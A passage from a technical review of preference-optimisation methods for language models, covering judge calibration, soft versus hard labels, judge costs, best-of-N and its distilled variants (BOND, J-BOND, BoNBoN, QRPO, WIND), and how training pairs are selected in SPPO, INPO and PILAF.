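The case for soft labels depends on the judge being calibrated, meaning that responses it gives a 0.7 chance of winning do win 70% of the time. An overconfident judge can distort win rates even if it favours the right response in every pair. The table shows what happens in the example if a judge doubles the log-odds of every result, or if it always names the more likely winner.

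| Judge | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Doubles the log-odds | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Always names the more likely winner | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

Doubling the log-odds puts C ahead of B. The judge that always picks the more likely winner puts C first, although C has the lowest true win rate, because it counts C's 60% chance of beating A as a certain win. Adding more opponents would make these estimates more precise but would not correct them.

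The last row also shows that hard labels do not automatically avoid the problem. Wu and colleagues define a hard label as a random outcome whose mean is the true preference probability. Verdicts from different people can approximate such a label, but verdicts from a language model that always gives the same answer for a pair cannot.

Bias matters more as the dataset grows. The judge that doubles the log-odds underestimates B's win rate by 0.055. An average of true hard labels has a typical error of that size after about 83 comparisons, and a smaller one after more. A regression that pools thousands of comparisons can therefore do better with noisy but unbiased labels than with precise but biased ones.

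One experiment suggests how many unbiased labels this might take. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations, on 500 original preference labels and uses it to label more pairs. The researchers then trained models with DPO on either the probe's labels or varying numbers of original ones. Training on original labels began to give better results than training on the probe's labels somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 original labels. The researchers expect this crossover to take more original labels with methods that tolerate noise better than DPO. The result fits the argument about bias, although the probe's labels may also contain random errors.

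### Variance-reduced preference optimization

There is a way to use a model's predicted preferences without inheriting its bias. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, call their version variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO). It starts from a dataset in which a known reference policy generated both responses to each prompt and a person supplied one hard label. An auxiliary model first learns to predict these labels. The main model then minimises a loss with three parts:

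1. The ordinary loss for the labelled pair is the starting point.
2. VRPO subtracts the loss that the auxiliary model would expect for that pair.
3. It adds the auxiliary model's expected loss averaged over all pairs that the reference policy could have generated for the prompt.

The last two parts have the same average, so they cancel in expectation even if the auxiliary model is wrong, as long as the reference policy is correct. If the auxiliary model is accurate, subtracting its prediction removes the noise from which pair the policy happened to generate, but not the noise in the person's verdict. VRPO therefore complements a soft label, which removes label noise but leaves opponent noise.

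The same correction would reduce the variance of a hard label for A's win rate only from 0.248 to 0.236. For B's win rate, the variance would fall from 0.250 to 0.198. An accurate soft label would reduce the variance far more in both cases, so the appeal of VRPO is that it protects against an inaccurate soft label.

Ye and colleagues prove that, with n labelled comparisons, the variance of the main model's estimated parameters under the ordinary loss minus their variance under VRPO equals a non-negative term proportional to 1/n, plus two error terms. One error term shrinks as 1/n^1.5. The other is proportional to the auxiliary model's squared worst-case error divided by n, so it becomes negligible relative to the non-negative term only if the auxiliary model improves as the data grow. Both estimators have bias of order 1/n.

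VRPO's gain disappears asymptotically if the main model is correctly specified, meaning that some setting of its parameters reproduces the true preferences. At that setting, the expected gradient is zero for every pair, so it does not matter which pairs the policy generated. VRPO helps when the main model cannot represent the preferences, as when a Bradley-Terry model is fitted to cyclic preferences.

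In their experiments, Ye and colleagues approximated the average over all pairs by sampling one new pair per prompt, which adds noise. Let L be the variance in the ordinary loss due to label noise, and V the variance due to the choice of pair. With an accurate auxiliary model and m new pairs, the variance for a given prompt is L + V/m. With m = 1 it is L + V, the same as without the correction. Resampling the pair on each pass through the data would help, because the average over passes would then include more pairs.

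The measured gains are still large. On a dataset of conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness, with a GPT model as judge, VRPO won 53% to 98% of comparisons against its baselines, including 78% to 81% against DPO. Its smallest advantage was over Dr. DPO, a variant designed for noisy labels, which it beat 64% of the time at sampling temperature 0 and 53% at temperature 1.

The most informative baseline is DPO with a hinge loss, since VRPO used the same loss with its correction added. VRPO won 81% to 84% of comparisons against this baseline. The researchers attribute this mainly to lower variance, but the main model may instead have learned from the auxiliary model's predictions on newly generated responses. The auxiliary model in this experiment was a general preference model, which can represent cyclic preferences. The win rates are consistent with either explanation.

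On AlpacaEval, VRPO beat the starting model 93.8% of the time, compared with 90.9% for Dr. DPO and 84.1% for DPO. Correcting for length shrank VRPO's lead over Dr. DPO to less than one point. VRPO also gained less on a summarisation dataset for which Ye and colleagues had only an approximate reference policy. All these gains are for a fixed set of human labels, and VRPO needs an extra model and extra responses to achieve them.

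*LLaDA 1.5* (2025) uses the name VRPO for a different method. The response probabilities of diffusion language models have to be estimated by sampling, and this method reduces the noise in those estimates.

### What each kind of judge costs

A transformer performs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it processes. An 8-billion-parameter policy therefore needs about 6.4 trillion operations to generate a 400-token response. PairRM, with 0.4 billion parameters, needs about 0.8 trillion to process 1,000 tokens containing a prompt and two responses. In this example, one comparison takes an eighth as much computation as generating one response.

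Comparing all pairs of five responses adds about 25% to the computation needed to generate them, and judging takes less computation than generation until the number of responses, K, reaches 17. Generation also tends to be slower per operation, because it produces one token at a time. With a judge this small, a response takes more computation than a comparison, so it makes sense to compare each response with several others. The benefit is limited because PairRM gives near-certain verdicts on similar responses, and adding opponents cannot correct those verdicts.

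With a large judge, comparisons become the scarce resource. By the same arithmetic, a 70-billion-parameter judge uses about 22 times as many operations for one comparison as the policy uses for one response. The two plans have the same noise per comparison, but the plan with two responses per prompt covers more prompts. The case for two responses is stronger if the judge can report calibrated probabilities.

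A commercial judge can still be cheap in absolute terms. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) reports that GPT-4o cost $0.0011 per preference label on school mathematics problems, at February 2025 prices. That price covers only about 440 input tokens, so longer conversations would cost more. The paper cites $0.67 per human label. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) puts the cost at $0.10 to $0.70 per pair and the time at 10 seconds to 5 minutes.

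| Judge | Cost per comparison | 50,000 comparisons | 200,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, February 2025 | $0.0011 | $55 | $220 |
| People, lowest estimate | $0.10 | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| People, highest estimate | $0.70 | $35,000 | $140,000 |

Querying the GPT-4o judge in both orders would double its costs to $110 and $440. Either plan is affordable for one round, but comparing all pairs soon becomes expensive as K grows. *TaP* (2025) collects responses from 65 language models for each prompt, which would give 2,080 pairs and cost about $2.29 per prompt to judge at $0.0011 each. To reduce the cost, it groups the responses into five clusters and keeps one from each, leaving ten pairs.

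With human judges, time is as much of a constraint as money. The Skywork team of fewer than 20 annotators produced about 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. At that rate, 50,000 comparisons would take 17 to 25 weeks and 200,000 would take 67 to 100. Each new round of policy training would be delayed until the labels were ready. Generating responses takes little time or money by comparison, so human labels are better used on two responses to each of many prompts, unless suitable prompts are hard to find.

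## Objectives that are not linear in the win rate

WIND and INPO can train on single comparisons because their targets are linear in the win rate, so a label that is right on average gives a target that is right on average. Other methods have targets that depend on the logarithm of a win rate, and computing such a target from a single comparison gives a value that is wrong even on average. Most of these methods train a model to reproduce best-of-N sampling, in which a model generates N responses and a reward model picks the one with the highest score.

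### What a single label can estimate

For a hard label v and any function f, the average of f(v) is (1 − p)f(0) + p·f(1), which is linear in the win rate p. A single hard label can therefore give unbiased estimates only of linear functions of p. Two independent labels can also estimate p² without bias, since the chance of winning both comparisons is p², and m independent labels can do the same for any polynomial of degree m or less. The logarithm is not a polynomial, so no fixed number of comparisons gives an unbiased estimate of log p for every p.

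If a response is compared once and loses, its estimated win rate is 0 and the log is minus infinity, so any practical method needs a rule for responses that never win. The table uses response A from the three-response example, with a true win rate of 0.54 and log 0.54 = −0.616. A is compared with K − 1 random opponents using hard labels, the self-comparison is left out, and zero wins count as half a win.

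| K | Chance of zero wins | Average of log(estimate) | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46% | −0.319 | +0.297 |
| 3 | 21% | −0.638 | −0.022 |
| 5 | 4.5% | −0.725 | −0.108 |
| 9 | 0.2% | −0.681 | −0.065 |
| 17 | 0.0004% | −0.646 | −0.029 |

The bias is small at K = 3 only because two effects nearly cancel. The logarithm is concave, which lowers the average below the true value, while the half-win rule raises it. Counting zero wins as a hundredth of a win would change the bias at K = 2 from +0.297 to −1.50. Once zero wins are rare, the bias is about −0.43/(K − 1), so reducing its magnitude to 0.001 requires more than 400 opponents.

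Adding prompts does not remove the bias. With K = 5, a regression on these estimates still converges to −0.725. The bias depends on the win rate, so it does not cancel in the normalising constant as a bias that was the same for every response would. For a response with a win rate of 0.1, the bias is +0.50 at K = 5, so bad responses look much better than they are.

Soft labels avoid log 0 unless the judge is certain, and they have less bias. For A, the average logarithm of one exact soft label is −0.637, a bias of −0.021.

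### The best-of-N policy

Let F(y) be the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher than y. This quantile is the win rate of y against the reference model when the judge always prefers the higher score and ties count as wins. Best-of-N sampling returns a response scoring no higher than y only if all N draws do, which has probability F(y)^N. If no two different responses have the same score, the probability of returning y itself is

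π_N(y) = F(y)^N − F₋(y)^N,

where F₋(y) is the share of responses that score strictly lower. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive this formula. For example, suppose a reward model ranks the three responses C, B, A from best to worst, with their usual probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Best-of-4 returns C with probability 0.59, B with 0.35 and A with 0.06.

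When each response is so rare that the same one almost never appears twice among the N draws, the formula simplifies to N · F(y)^(N−1) · π_ref(y), or

log(π_N(y)/π_ref(y)) = (N − 1) log F(y) + log N.

The log-ratio is linear in log F(y), not in F(y). Errors in the quantile also matter more as N grows. Estimating a quantile of 0.54 as 0.50 lowers a response's best-of-16 probability by about two-thirds.

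A policy whose log-ratio is linear in F(y) has almost the same win rate as best-of-N at the same KL divergence. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) show in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* that the policy with the highest win rate against the reference model, for a given KL divergence from it, is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(c·F(y)) for some constant c. Best-of-N wins N/(N+1) of its comparisons at a KL divergence of log N − (N−1)/N. The last column of the table, calculated from their formulas, gives the highest possible win rate at the same divergence.

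| N | KL divergence | Best-of-N | Exponential policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80.0% | 80.4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 94.1% |

Beirami and colleagues show that the best-of-N formulas for win rate and divergence are upper bounds. If a model has only two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, but the formula grows without limit as N increases. The divergence formula is accurate for long responses because its error is at most 2N(N−1) times the probability of the most likely response, and any single long response is usually very improbable.

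The two policies differ in how often they choose bad responses. When the exponential policy has the same divergence as best-of-4, it chooses from the worst tenth of reference responses 0.47% of the time, compared with 0.01% for best-of-4. The logarithm is therefore worth the extra effort mainly when rare bad responses matter more than the average win rate.

### How BOND and J-BOND estimate the quantile

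Best-of-N sampling takes N times as much compute per answer. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) trains a policy to produce the same distribution with one response. The first part of its loss trains the policy to imitate best-of-N samples, each of which requires N draws from the reference model. The second is a policy gradient with log F(y) as the reward and a penalty weight of 1/(N−1). With this reward and weight, best-of-N is the optimal policy.

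BOND estimates F(y) by generating reference responses to the same prompt and counting how many score no higher than y. In their summarisation experiments, Sessa and colleagues used 16 reference responses per prompt in training and 32 in evaluation. Each response needs only one reward score, and comparing the scores requires no further queries, so generation takes most of the compute.

With 16 references, the bias for a middling response is small (last row of the first table). But a response at the 5th percentile has a 44% chance of scoring below all 16, which gives log 0. So the estimate is least reliable for bad responses, where the logarithm makes the most difference.

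Sessa and colleagues also tried learning the quantile. They trained a second language model with cross-entropy to predict whether a random reference response scores no higher than y, using one reference response per prompt. The prediction that minimizes this loss is F(y), by the same conditional-mean argument that supports WIND. Taking the logarithm of the model's prediction therefore gives the logarithm of an average instead of the average of a logarithm. The results were very similar to those with 16 references. One comparison per prompt can thus be enough for a logarithmic objective if a separate model estimates the average first, although any error in that model's prediction carries over into the logarithm.

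J-BOND, the practical version, avoids large N by repeating best-of-2. Applying best-of-2 to a best-of-2 policy gives best-of-4, and five rounds give best-of-32. The reference for each step is an anchor policy, whose weights are a slowly moving average of the trained model's weights. For each prompt, J-BOND draws one response from the policy and two from the anchor. It trains the policy to imitate the better anchor response and compares the policy's own response with both.

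Two anchor responses are too few to estimate log F(y), so J-BOND uses a different reward. A response gets −log 16, about −2.77, if it scores below both anchors, and 0 otherwise. Its average reward is −2.77 · (1 − F(y))², a quadratic in F(y) that two comparisons can estimate without bias. Sessa and colleagues chose −log 16 so that this average equals log F(y) at the median.

| Quantile F(y) | log F(y) | Average J-BOND reward |
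|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −4.61 | −2.72 |
| 0.1 | −2.30 | −2.25 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 0.9 | −0.11 | −0.03 |

The quadratic is close to the logarithm except for the very worst responses, where the logarithm falls without limit. J-BOND thus replaces the original objective with one that it can estimate with its sample size, but that penalizes terrible responses less.

### A fixed target for the best and worst responses

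Gui and colleagues' training method, BoNBoN, doesn't estimate quantiles at all. It draws n responses from the reference model and trains on the best and worst, partly by imitating the best and partly with the IPO loss. The target for the difference between their log-ratios is the average difference under the best-of-n policy. Because the quantiles of reference responses are uniform between 0 and 1, this average has an exact value:

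(n − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1)).

It is 1 for n = 2 and about 18.2 for n = 8. The IPO penalty weight therefore does not need tuning. In the paper's experiments with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, DPO and IPO could match BoNBoN's win rates only by moving much further from the reference model, in some cases nearly doubling the average response length.

The best-of-n policy minimises the imitation part of the loss but, at n = 2, not the IPO part, although Gui and colleagues say it minimises both. Zhang and colleagues showed for INPO that a constant target for the winner's log-ratio minus the loser's makes the log-ratio linear in the win rate. With a target of 1, the minimiser is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(2F(y)), and its loss is 1/3. The best-of-2 policy has a loss of 1, the same as the untrained reference model. The squared error also depends on how the difference varies from pair to pair,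 so a target that is correct on average over pairs is not enough. The mistake about best-of-n matters little in practice, because the exponential policy wins 65.7% of comparisons against the reference model, one point less than best-of-2.

### Replacing the logarithm with the win rate

Yang and colleagues arrived at WIND by asking where repeated best-of-N leads. They consider a general version in which each new policy is a weighted geometric mean of the best-of-N policy, the current policy and the reference model. Substituting the formula for best-of-N into this mean, with the weights they choose and again ignoring repeated responses, gives

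π′(y) ∝ π(y)^(1/(1+βη)) · π_ref(y)^(βη/(1+βη)) · exp(η log p(y)/(1+βη)).

This is WIND's exact update with log p(y) in place of p(y). N affects only the weights in the mean and cancels out of the update.

Yang and colleagues prove that this process converges to an equilibrium of a game in which each player's payoff is the average logarithm of its responses' win rates, minus the KL penalty. Without mixing, repeated best-of-N converges to an equilibrium of the same game without the penalty. This game is harder to solve than the ordinary win-rate game because one player's gain is no longer the other's loss, there may be several equilibria, and the logarithm makes the payoffs hard to estimate.

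They therefore substitute the ordinary game and prove that little changes when β is small. At β = 0, the equilibrium that repeated best-of-N reaches also solves the ordinary game. For β below a threshold that depends on the reference model, the sum of absolute differences between the two equilibria's probabilities is at most

4 · (number of responses that are not the best) · exp(−b/(4β)),

where b is the reference model's probability of giving a best response. The substitution makes the regression target linear again, which is why WIND can use two responses per prompt.

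How small β must be depends on b. In Yang and colleagues' test, each prompt had 100 equally likely responses, so b was 0.01. With β = 0.01, the bound on the distance is about 308, although the distance can never exceed 2. The measured equilibria were nevertheless very close for small β.

A direct calculation explains this. Always giving the best response is an equilibrium of the logarithmic game for any β, because every other response then has a win rate of 0 and a payoff of minus infinity. In the ordinary game, if nearly all the probability is on the best response, it has a win rate of about 1/2 and the others have win rates near 0. The odds of giving any other response are then about

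((1 − b)/b) · exp(−1/(2β)).

With b = 0.01, this is 0.0045 at β = 0.05, so the two equilibria are close, but 0.67 at β = 0.1, which is no longer small. For a language model, b can be extremely low. If the best response to a prompt has probability 10⁻⁵⁰, β must be below about 0.004 for the two equilibria to be close.

At larger values of β, WIND solves a different problem from iterated best-of-N. If every response is rare and β = 0.1, the ordinary equilibrium puts half its probability on the top 0.7% of reference responses, while the logarithmic game has an equilibrium that always gives the best one. The penalised win-rate game is still a reasonable objective, and some variety among very good answers may be better than none. But the equivalence theorem is weak evidence that WIND reproduces iterated best-of-N in a real model.

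### Ranks among reference responses

Quantiles can also make the normalising constant exact. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, propose QRPO, which uses F(y) itself as the reward. The optimal policy under the KL penalty satisfies

log(π′(y)/π_ref(y)) = F(y)/β − log Z.

Since the quantiles of reference responses are uniform, Z is the average of exp(t/β) for t between 0 and 1:

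Z = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

This value is the same for every prompt and equals SPPO's constant for a strict ordering, with η = 1/β. The resulting policy is the exponential one that Gui and colleagues found optimal.

Knowing Z exactly lets QRPO fit one response at a time with the correct constant. Estimating Z from raw rewards would be infeasible because Z is an average of exponentials, dominated by rare, very high rewards. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that if rewards follow a standard normal distribution and β = 0.1, a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples.

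With β = 0.1, log Z is about 7.7, so a response's probability rises only if it scores above about 77% of reference responses. If QRPO uses a single reference response, the target for the log-ratio is 2.3 when the training response scores at least as high and −7.7 when it scores lower. These targets are crude, but their average is correct because the target is linear in F(y). The exact constant requires a judge that ranks responses strictly. A noisy or cyclic judge gives win rates that are not uniform. A reward with only a few possible values produces many ties, and Matrenok and colleagues derive a separate version for that case.

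The reference model does not change during training, so QRPO can draw its reference responses once, store their scores and reuse them throughout, including in later runs with a different β. SPPO and WIND, by contrast, need new opponents each round. Reuse also has drawbacks:

- Repeated passes over the data see the same errors in the quantiles, so those errors don't average out between passes.
- If the policy improves far beyond the reference model, nearly all its responses have quantiles close to 1. Matrenok and colleagues suggest updating the reference model, which requires new samples.
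- They also suggest training on the reference responses themselves. If a response then counts as one of its own n references, its estimated quantile is too high by (1 − F(y))/n on average, and with one reference it is always 1. Leaving the response out of its own count fixes this.

Matrenok and colleagues used between 1 and 20 reference responses per prompt. In an ablation with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the trained model's reward rose steadily with more references when the reference model had generated the training responses, but one or three references were nearly as good as many when a stronger model had generated them. The researchers explain that responses from a stronger model fall in the sparse upper tail of the reference scores, where extra samples add little precision.

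The variance of the estimates fits this pattern, since one comparison has variance F(y)(1 − F(y)), which is 0.25 for a median response but 0.05 for one at the 95th percentile. Matrenok and colleagues used one reference per prompt for their main results on the dataset from the stronger model and three for those on UltraFeedback. With a single reference, the Llama model's length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate was 50.6%, compared with 46.3% to 49.2% for the pairwise methods DPO, REBEL and SimPO.

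QRPO can also apply a function to the quantile before training, and Z remains known. With the logarithm, Z = β/(β+1) and the optimal policy is best-of-N with N = 1/β + 1. In preliminary experiments this version did slightly worse than the plain quantile. Matrenok and colleagues attribute such differences to how each function affects optimisation. Bias in the estimated logarithm is another possible cause, especially with few references.

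### Errors in the ranking

More reference samples make F(y) a more precise estimate of the quantile under the reward model, but the reward model may rank responses wrongly. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure this error by how often the reward model and the true ranking disagree about two random reference responses. Earlier theory used the squared error of the rewards, but rescaling the rewards changes that error without changing which response best-of-N picks. Using the pairwise measure, they prove that best-of-N is optimal for win rate if N is well chosen, but a large N still lets it exploit the reward model's mistakes.

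A simple bound shows why N has to be limited. Let ε be the rate of disagreement. Averaged over reference responses, the quantile is wrong by at most ε. Best-of-N makes any response at most N times as likely as it was under the reference model, so the average error among the responses it returns is at most Nε. The true win rate against the reference model is therefore at least

N/(N+1) − Nε.

With ε = 0.01, this guarantee peaks at 81% when N = 9 and falls to zero at N = 99. The bound describes the worst case, where the reward model's mistakes are concentrated among the responses it scores highest. Sriraman and Block propose a modified best-of-N that penalises responses the reference model is unlikely to give, and prove that its performance does not decline as N grows.

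## Drawing many responses to choose the training pair

SPPO draws five responses to each prompt but trains on only two of them. The other three serve as opponents, and they also give SPPO more candidates from which to pick a clearly good response and a clearly bad one. Picking the best and worst responses can improve training even when the win-rate estimates are no more accurate.

### Why extreme pairs teach more

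Two random responses are often about equally good, so the winner may differ from the loser mainly in ways unrelated to quality. Suppose the judge's scores are normally distributed and weakly correlated with the use of numbered steps. Winners will then use numbered steps slightly more often than losers. That difference grows in proportion to the score gap within the pair, while its random variation hardly changes. The number of pairs needed to detect the effect therefore falls with the square of the gap.

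| K | Average score gap, in standard deviations | Random pairs that one selected pair is worth | Value per response generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.69 | 2.25 | 1.50 |
| 5 | 2.33 | 4.25 | 1.70 |
| 8 | 2.85 | 6.37 | 1.59 |
| 20 | 3.73 | 10.96 | 1.10 |
| 200 | 5.49 | 23.69 | 0.24 |

A pair made from the best and worst of five responses is worth 4.25 random pairs but takes only 2.5 times as many responses as one random pair. The benefit per response peaks when five responses are drawn and disappears by about 25. These figures assume that the judge ranks the responses correctly. A judge that makes mistakes selects less extreme pairs.

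Selection also affects how to interpret SPPO's own test of K. When Wu and colleagues reduced K to 2, they still generated five responses and used all five to choose the pair, so only the win-rate estimate used fewer responses. The test therefore shows how much SPPO depends on accurate estimates once it has a good pair, but it does not show how well SPPO would train on two random responses.

### Selecting and scoring with the same comparisons

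If the judge follows a strict ordering, the best of K responses has an expected true win rate of K/(K+1), as in best-of-N sampling. For five responses this is 5/6, or about 0.83. But SPPO's estimate for the best response is always 0.9, because it beats the other four and ties with itself. Without the self-comparison, the estimate would be 1.0.

The estimate is too high because it uses the same comparisons that were used to select the response. A response comes first partly because its opponents happened to be weak, and a newly drawn opponent would beat it one time in six. The worst response's estimate of 0.1 is too low, since its expected true win rate is 1/6.

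Leaving out the self-comparison removes a bias for an unselected response, but for the best of five it increases the error from 0.07 to 0.17, because the self-comparison's shrinkage towards 1/2 had been offsetting part of the selection bias. Under a strict ordering, a better correction is to add one imaginary win and one imaginary loss to each response's record. The estimate becomes (wins + 1)/(K + 1), which gives exactly 5/6 for the best of five and 1/6 for the worst.

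A noisy judge makes the problem worse. Suppose all five responses are equally good and each hard label is a fair coin flip. The top-scoring response still wins 3.29 of its four comparisons on average, so SPPO's formula gives it about 0.76 when its true win rate is 0.5. Adding the imaginary win and loss only reduces this to 0.71. Exact soft labels would avoid the error in this example because every comparison would give 0.5. With any judge, comparing the selected responses with newly drawn opponents gives unbiased estimates, but it requires extra responses and comparisons.

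At SPPO's step size, the bias under a strict ordering does little harm. The policy can't reach the targets anyway, so an estimate of 0.9 instead of 0.83 mainly makes the push on the winner 1.2 times as strong. With the coin-flip judge, the winner is random, so the pushes tend to cancel across prompts. But each push is still about two-thirds as strong as under a strict ordering, so prompts that carry no information add a good deal of noise.

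### How many responses the methods draw in practice

The INPO algorithm draws two responses per prompt, but Zhang and colleagues drew eight in their experiments. When a reward model was the judge, they took the responses with the highest and lowest scores. When the judge could only compare pairs, they ran a tournament:

1. Four comparisons split the eight responses into four winners and four losers.
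2. Three comparisons among the winners find the best response.
3. Three comparisons among the losers find the worst.
4. One last comparison checks the best against the worst, and the pair goes into the training data only if the supposed best wins.

These 11 comparisons are fewer than the 28 needed to compare every pair of eight responses. But SPPO uses five responses, and comparing every pair of them takes 10 comparisons. So although INPO avoids estimating win rates, in these experiments it used three more responses and one more comparison per prompt than SPPO. A tournament is also less reliable than an average over all opponents, because a single loss eliminates a response. If the best response wins each comparison with probability 0.8, it wins all three rounds only 51% of the time.

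The practical version of DNO, from *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024), draws K responses to each prompt and adds one from a stronger teacher model. GPT-4 scored all the candidates for a prompt side by side, which avoids a separate query for every pair. In an experiment with 600,000 training inputs, annotation still cost about $34,000 in each of six rounds, and training was the cheapest step.

The re-implementation in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* drew five responses (K = 5) in its main runs. Varying K from one to seven changed the length-corrected win rate by at most 2.1 points, while removing the teacher's responses was one of the changes that lowered it by 6 to 10 points. Even when K = 1, the single drawn response can be paired with the teacher's, which may explain why K mattered so little. The number of training pairs also changed with K, and each setting had only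 one run, so this is weak evidence about K itself.

WIND's algorithm needs two responses. Yang and colleagues may also have drawn two in their language-model experiments. Their change to SPPO's sampling is consistent with that number but does not confirm it.

### Selection and INPO's proof

INPO can replace two win rates with one label only if both responses are independent draws from the current policy. Choosing the best and worst of many responses breaks this condition. The selected responses no longer follow the policy's distribution, because the winner is skewed towards high win rates and the loser towards low ones. They are also dependent, since the worst response can't be better than the best.

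In the three-response example, ranking a very large sample by win rate would always select A as the best and C as the worst. The correct difference for this pair (without a penalty) is 0.11η, but the judge's labels give an average target of −0.10η. Keeping only the pairs that A wins, as INPO's final check does, would make the target 0.5η, which is too high. B never appears in a pair, so the loss does not directly constrain it.

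Selection can also make the update too small. Under a strict ordering, training on random pairs makes the best response's log-ratio η higher than the worst one's. With a large K, nearly every pair contains one response from the top and one from the bottom, but the target is still η/2, so the fitted difference between them is about half what it should be. The update still favours better responses, which may be enough in practice, but it is not the exact update that INPO's convergence theorems assume.

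### Scaling to hundreds of responses

Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, tested how much it helps to select the training pair from many responses. They used two versions each of Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B: a base model they had fine-tuned on conversations, and the developer's instruction-tuned model. Each model generated up to 200 responses per prompt, a reward model scored them, and DPO trained the model on one pair per prompt. Because DPO needs no win-rate estimate, the number of responses could affect the results only through the choice of pair. The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates.

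| Model | Before DPO | Best and worst of 2 | Best and worst of 5 | Best and worst of 200 | Best of 200, less extreme loser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama base | 7.5% | 10.7% | 16.6% | 16.8% | 19.1% |
| Llama Instruct | 23.8% | 31.9% | 45.2% | 43.1% | 48.1% |
| Mistral base | 6.9% | 15.1% | 16.0% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Mistral Instruct | 17.6% | 22.0% | 31.0% | 33.5% | 34.2% |

Going from two responses to five helped every model, and added 13 points for Llama Instruct. This is good evidence that selecting the training pair helps, because nothing else about the training data changed. Going from five to 200 brought no consistent gain. Llama Instruct declined most clearly, scoring 45.2% with 5 responses, 46.9% with 20, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. AlpacaEval has 805 questions, so sampling error alone can be nearly two points, and some of the smaller differences may be noise.

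To find the cause, Xiao and colleagues picked out seven responses to each prompt: the best, the worst, and those closest to the mean score and to one and two standard deviations on either side of it. They trained each of the four starting models separately on each of the 21 possible pairs. The problem was using the worst response as the loser. Replacing it with the response two standard deviations below the mean raised the win rate of all four models by 0.7 to 5.0 points (last column). The models learned almost nothing from pairs of two very good responses. Llama Instruct reached a win rate of only 25.9% when trained on the best response paired with the response two standard deviations above the mean.

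Xiao and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, since the most extreme pairs gave the lowest training loss but not the best models. They also argue theoretically that large score gaps saturate the DPO loss. But that argument substitutes the reward model's scores for the policy's log-ratios in the loss, and the log-ratios all start at zero whatever the scores are. A simpler possibility is that the worst of 200 responses is often a rare failure, so the model can reduce its loss by learning to avoid something it seldom does.

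The proposed rule uses the highest-scoring of all n responses as the winner and the lowest-scoring of five random responses as the loser. With this rule, raising n from 5 to 200 improved all four models, although Llama Instruct got slightly worse between 100 and 200.

Xiao and colleagues describe the lowest-scoring of five responses as a stand-in for a response two standard deviations below the mean. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five averages only 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and it would take about 27 draws to average two. The rule probably works because the rejected response's exact position matters little. Rejected responses one standard deviation below the mean gave results within 2.6 points of those two below.

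The returns still diminish quickly. With 400 responses and a loser two standard deviations below the mean, Llama Instruct reached 49.1%. That is about four points higher than it reached with the best and worst of five, but it required 80 times as many responses.

### Changing where the pairs come from

Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *PILAF*, look for better pairs without generating many candidates. Half the time, PILAF draws both responses from the current policy. Otherwise, it draws one from each of two modified policies:

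π₊(y) ∝ π(y) · (π(y)/π_ref(y))^β

π₋(y) ∝ π(y) · (π_ref(y)/π(y))^β.

π₊ extrapolates beyond the current policy, away from the reference model, and π₋ interpolates back towards it. Suppose the odds of drawing one response instead of another are e^10 times as high under the current policy as under the reference model. With β = 0.1, π₊ multiplies the current policy's odds by e, about 2.7, and π₋ divides them by e. In practice, PILAF approximates both policies one token at a time by combining the two models' outputs. Running both models raises the average number of forward passes per pair from two to three.

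PILAF corrects for DPO giving too little weight to lopsided pairs. DPO's gradient contains a factor of about q(1 − q), where q is the Bradley-Terry probability, implied by the policy's log-ratios, that one response beats the other. This factor is 0.25 for an even pair but only 0.0475 when q is 0.95. In the theoretical version of PILAF, the mixture of policies draws a pair with q = 0.95 about 5.3 times as often, relative to an even pair, as plain sampling would. This cancels the factor, so DPO's gradient points in the direction that most increases the true reward minus the KL penalty, apart from a second-order error. INPO's squared-error loss has no such factor and doesn't need this correction.

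Feng and colleagues also observe that a label is most informative when the two responses are of similar quality, provided they differ in ways the model can learn from. Differences in the labels explain the apparent conflict with the finding that a model learns almost nothing from pairs of two very good responses. In Feng and colleagues' theory, labels are random, so the share of wins across many close pairs reveals small differences in quality. In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, the response with the higher reward model score always wins, and DPO treats a tiny lead the same as a large one.

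Feng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with β = 0.1, using a reward model in place of human judges. The table compares PILAF with two alternatives. The objective is the reward minus β times the KL divergence. The reward, KL divergence and first objective columns come from the second round of iterative training, because in the first round the policy equals the reference model and PILAF is identical to plain sampling. The last column comes from training that draws new responses at every step.

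| Sampling | Generation cost per pair | Reward | KL divergence | Objective | Objective, new responses at every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two from the policy | 2 | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 | −7.11 |
| Best and worst of 8 | 8 | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 | −6.77 |
| PILAF | 3 | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 | −6.42 |

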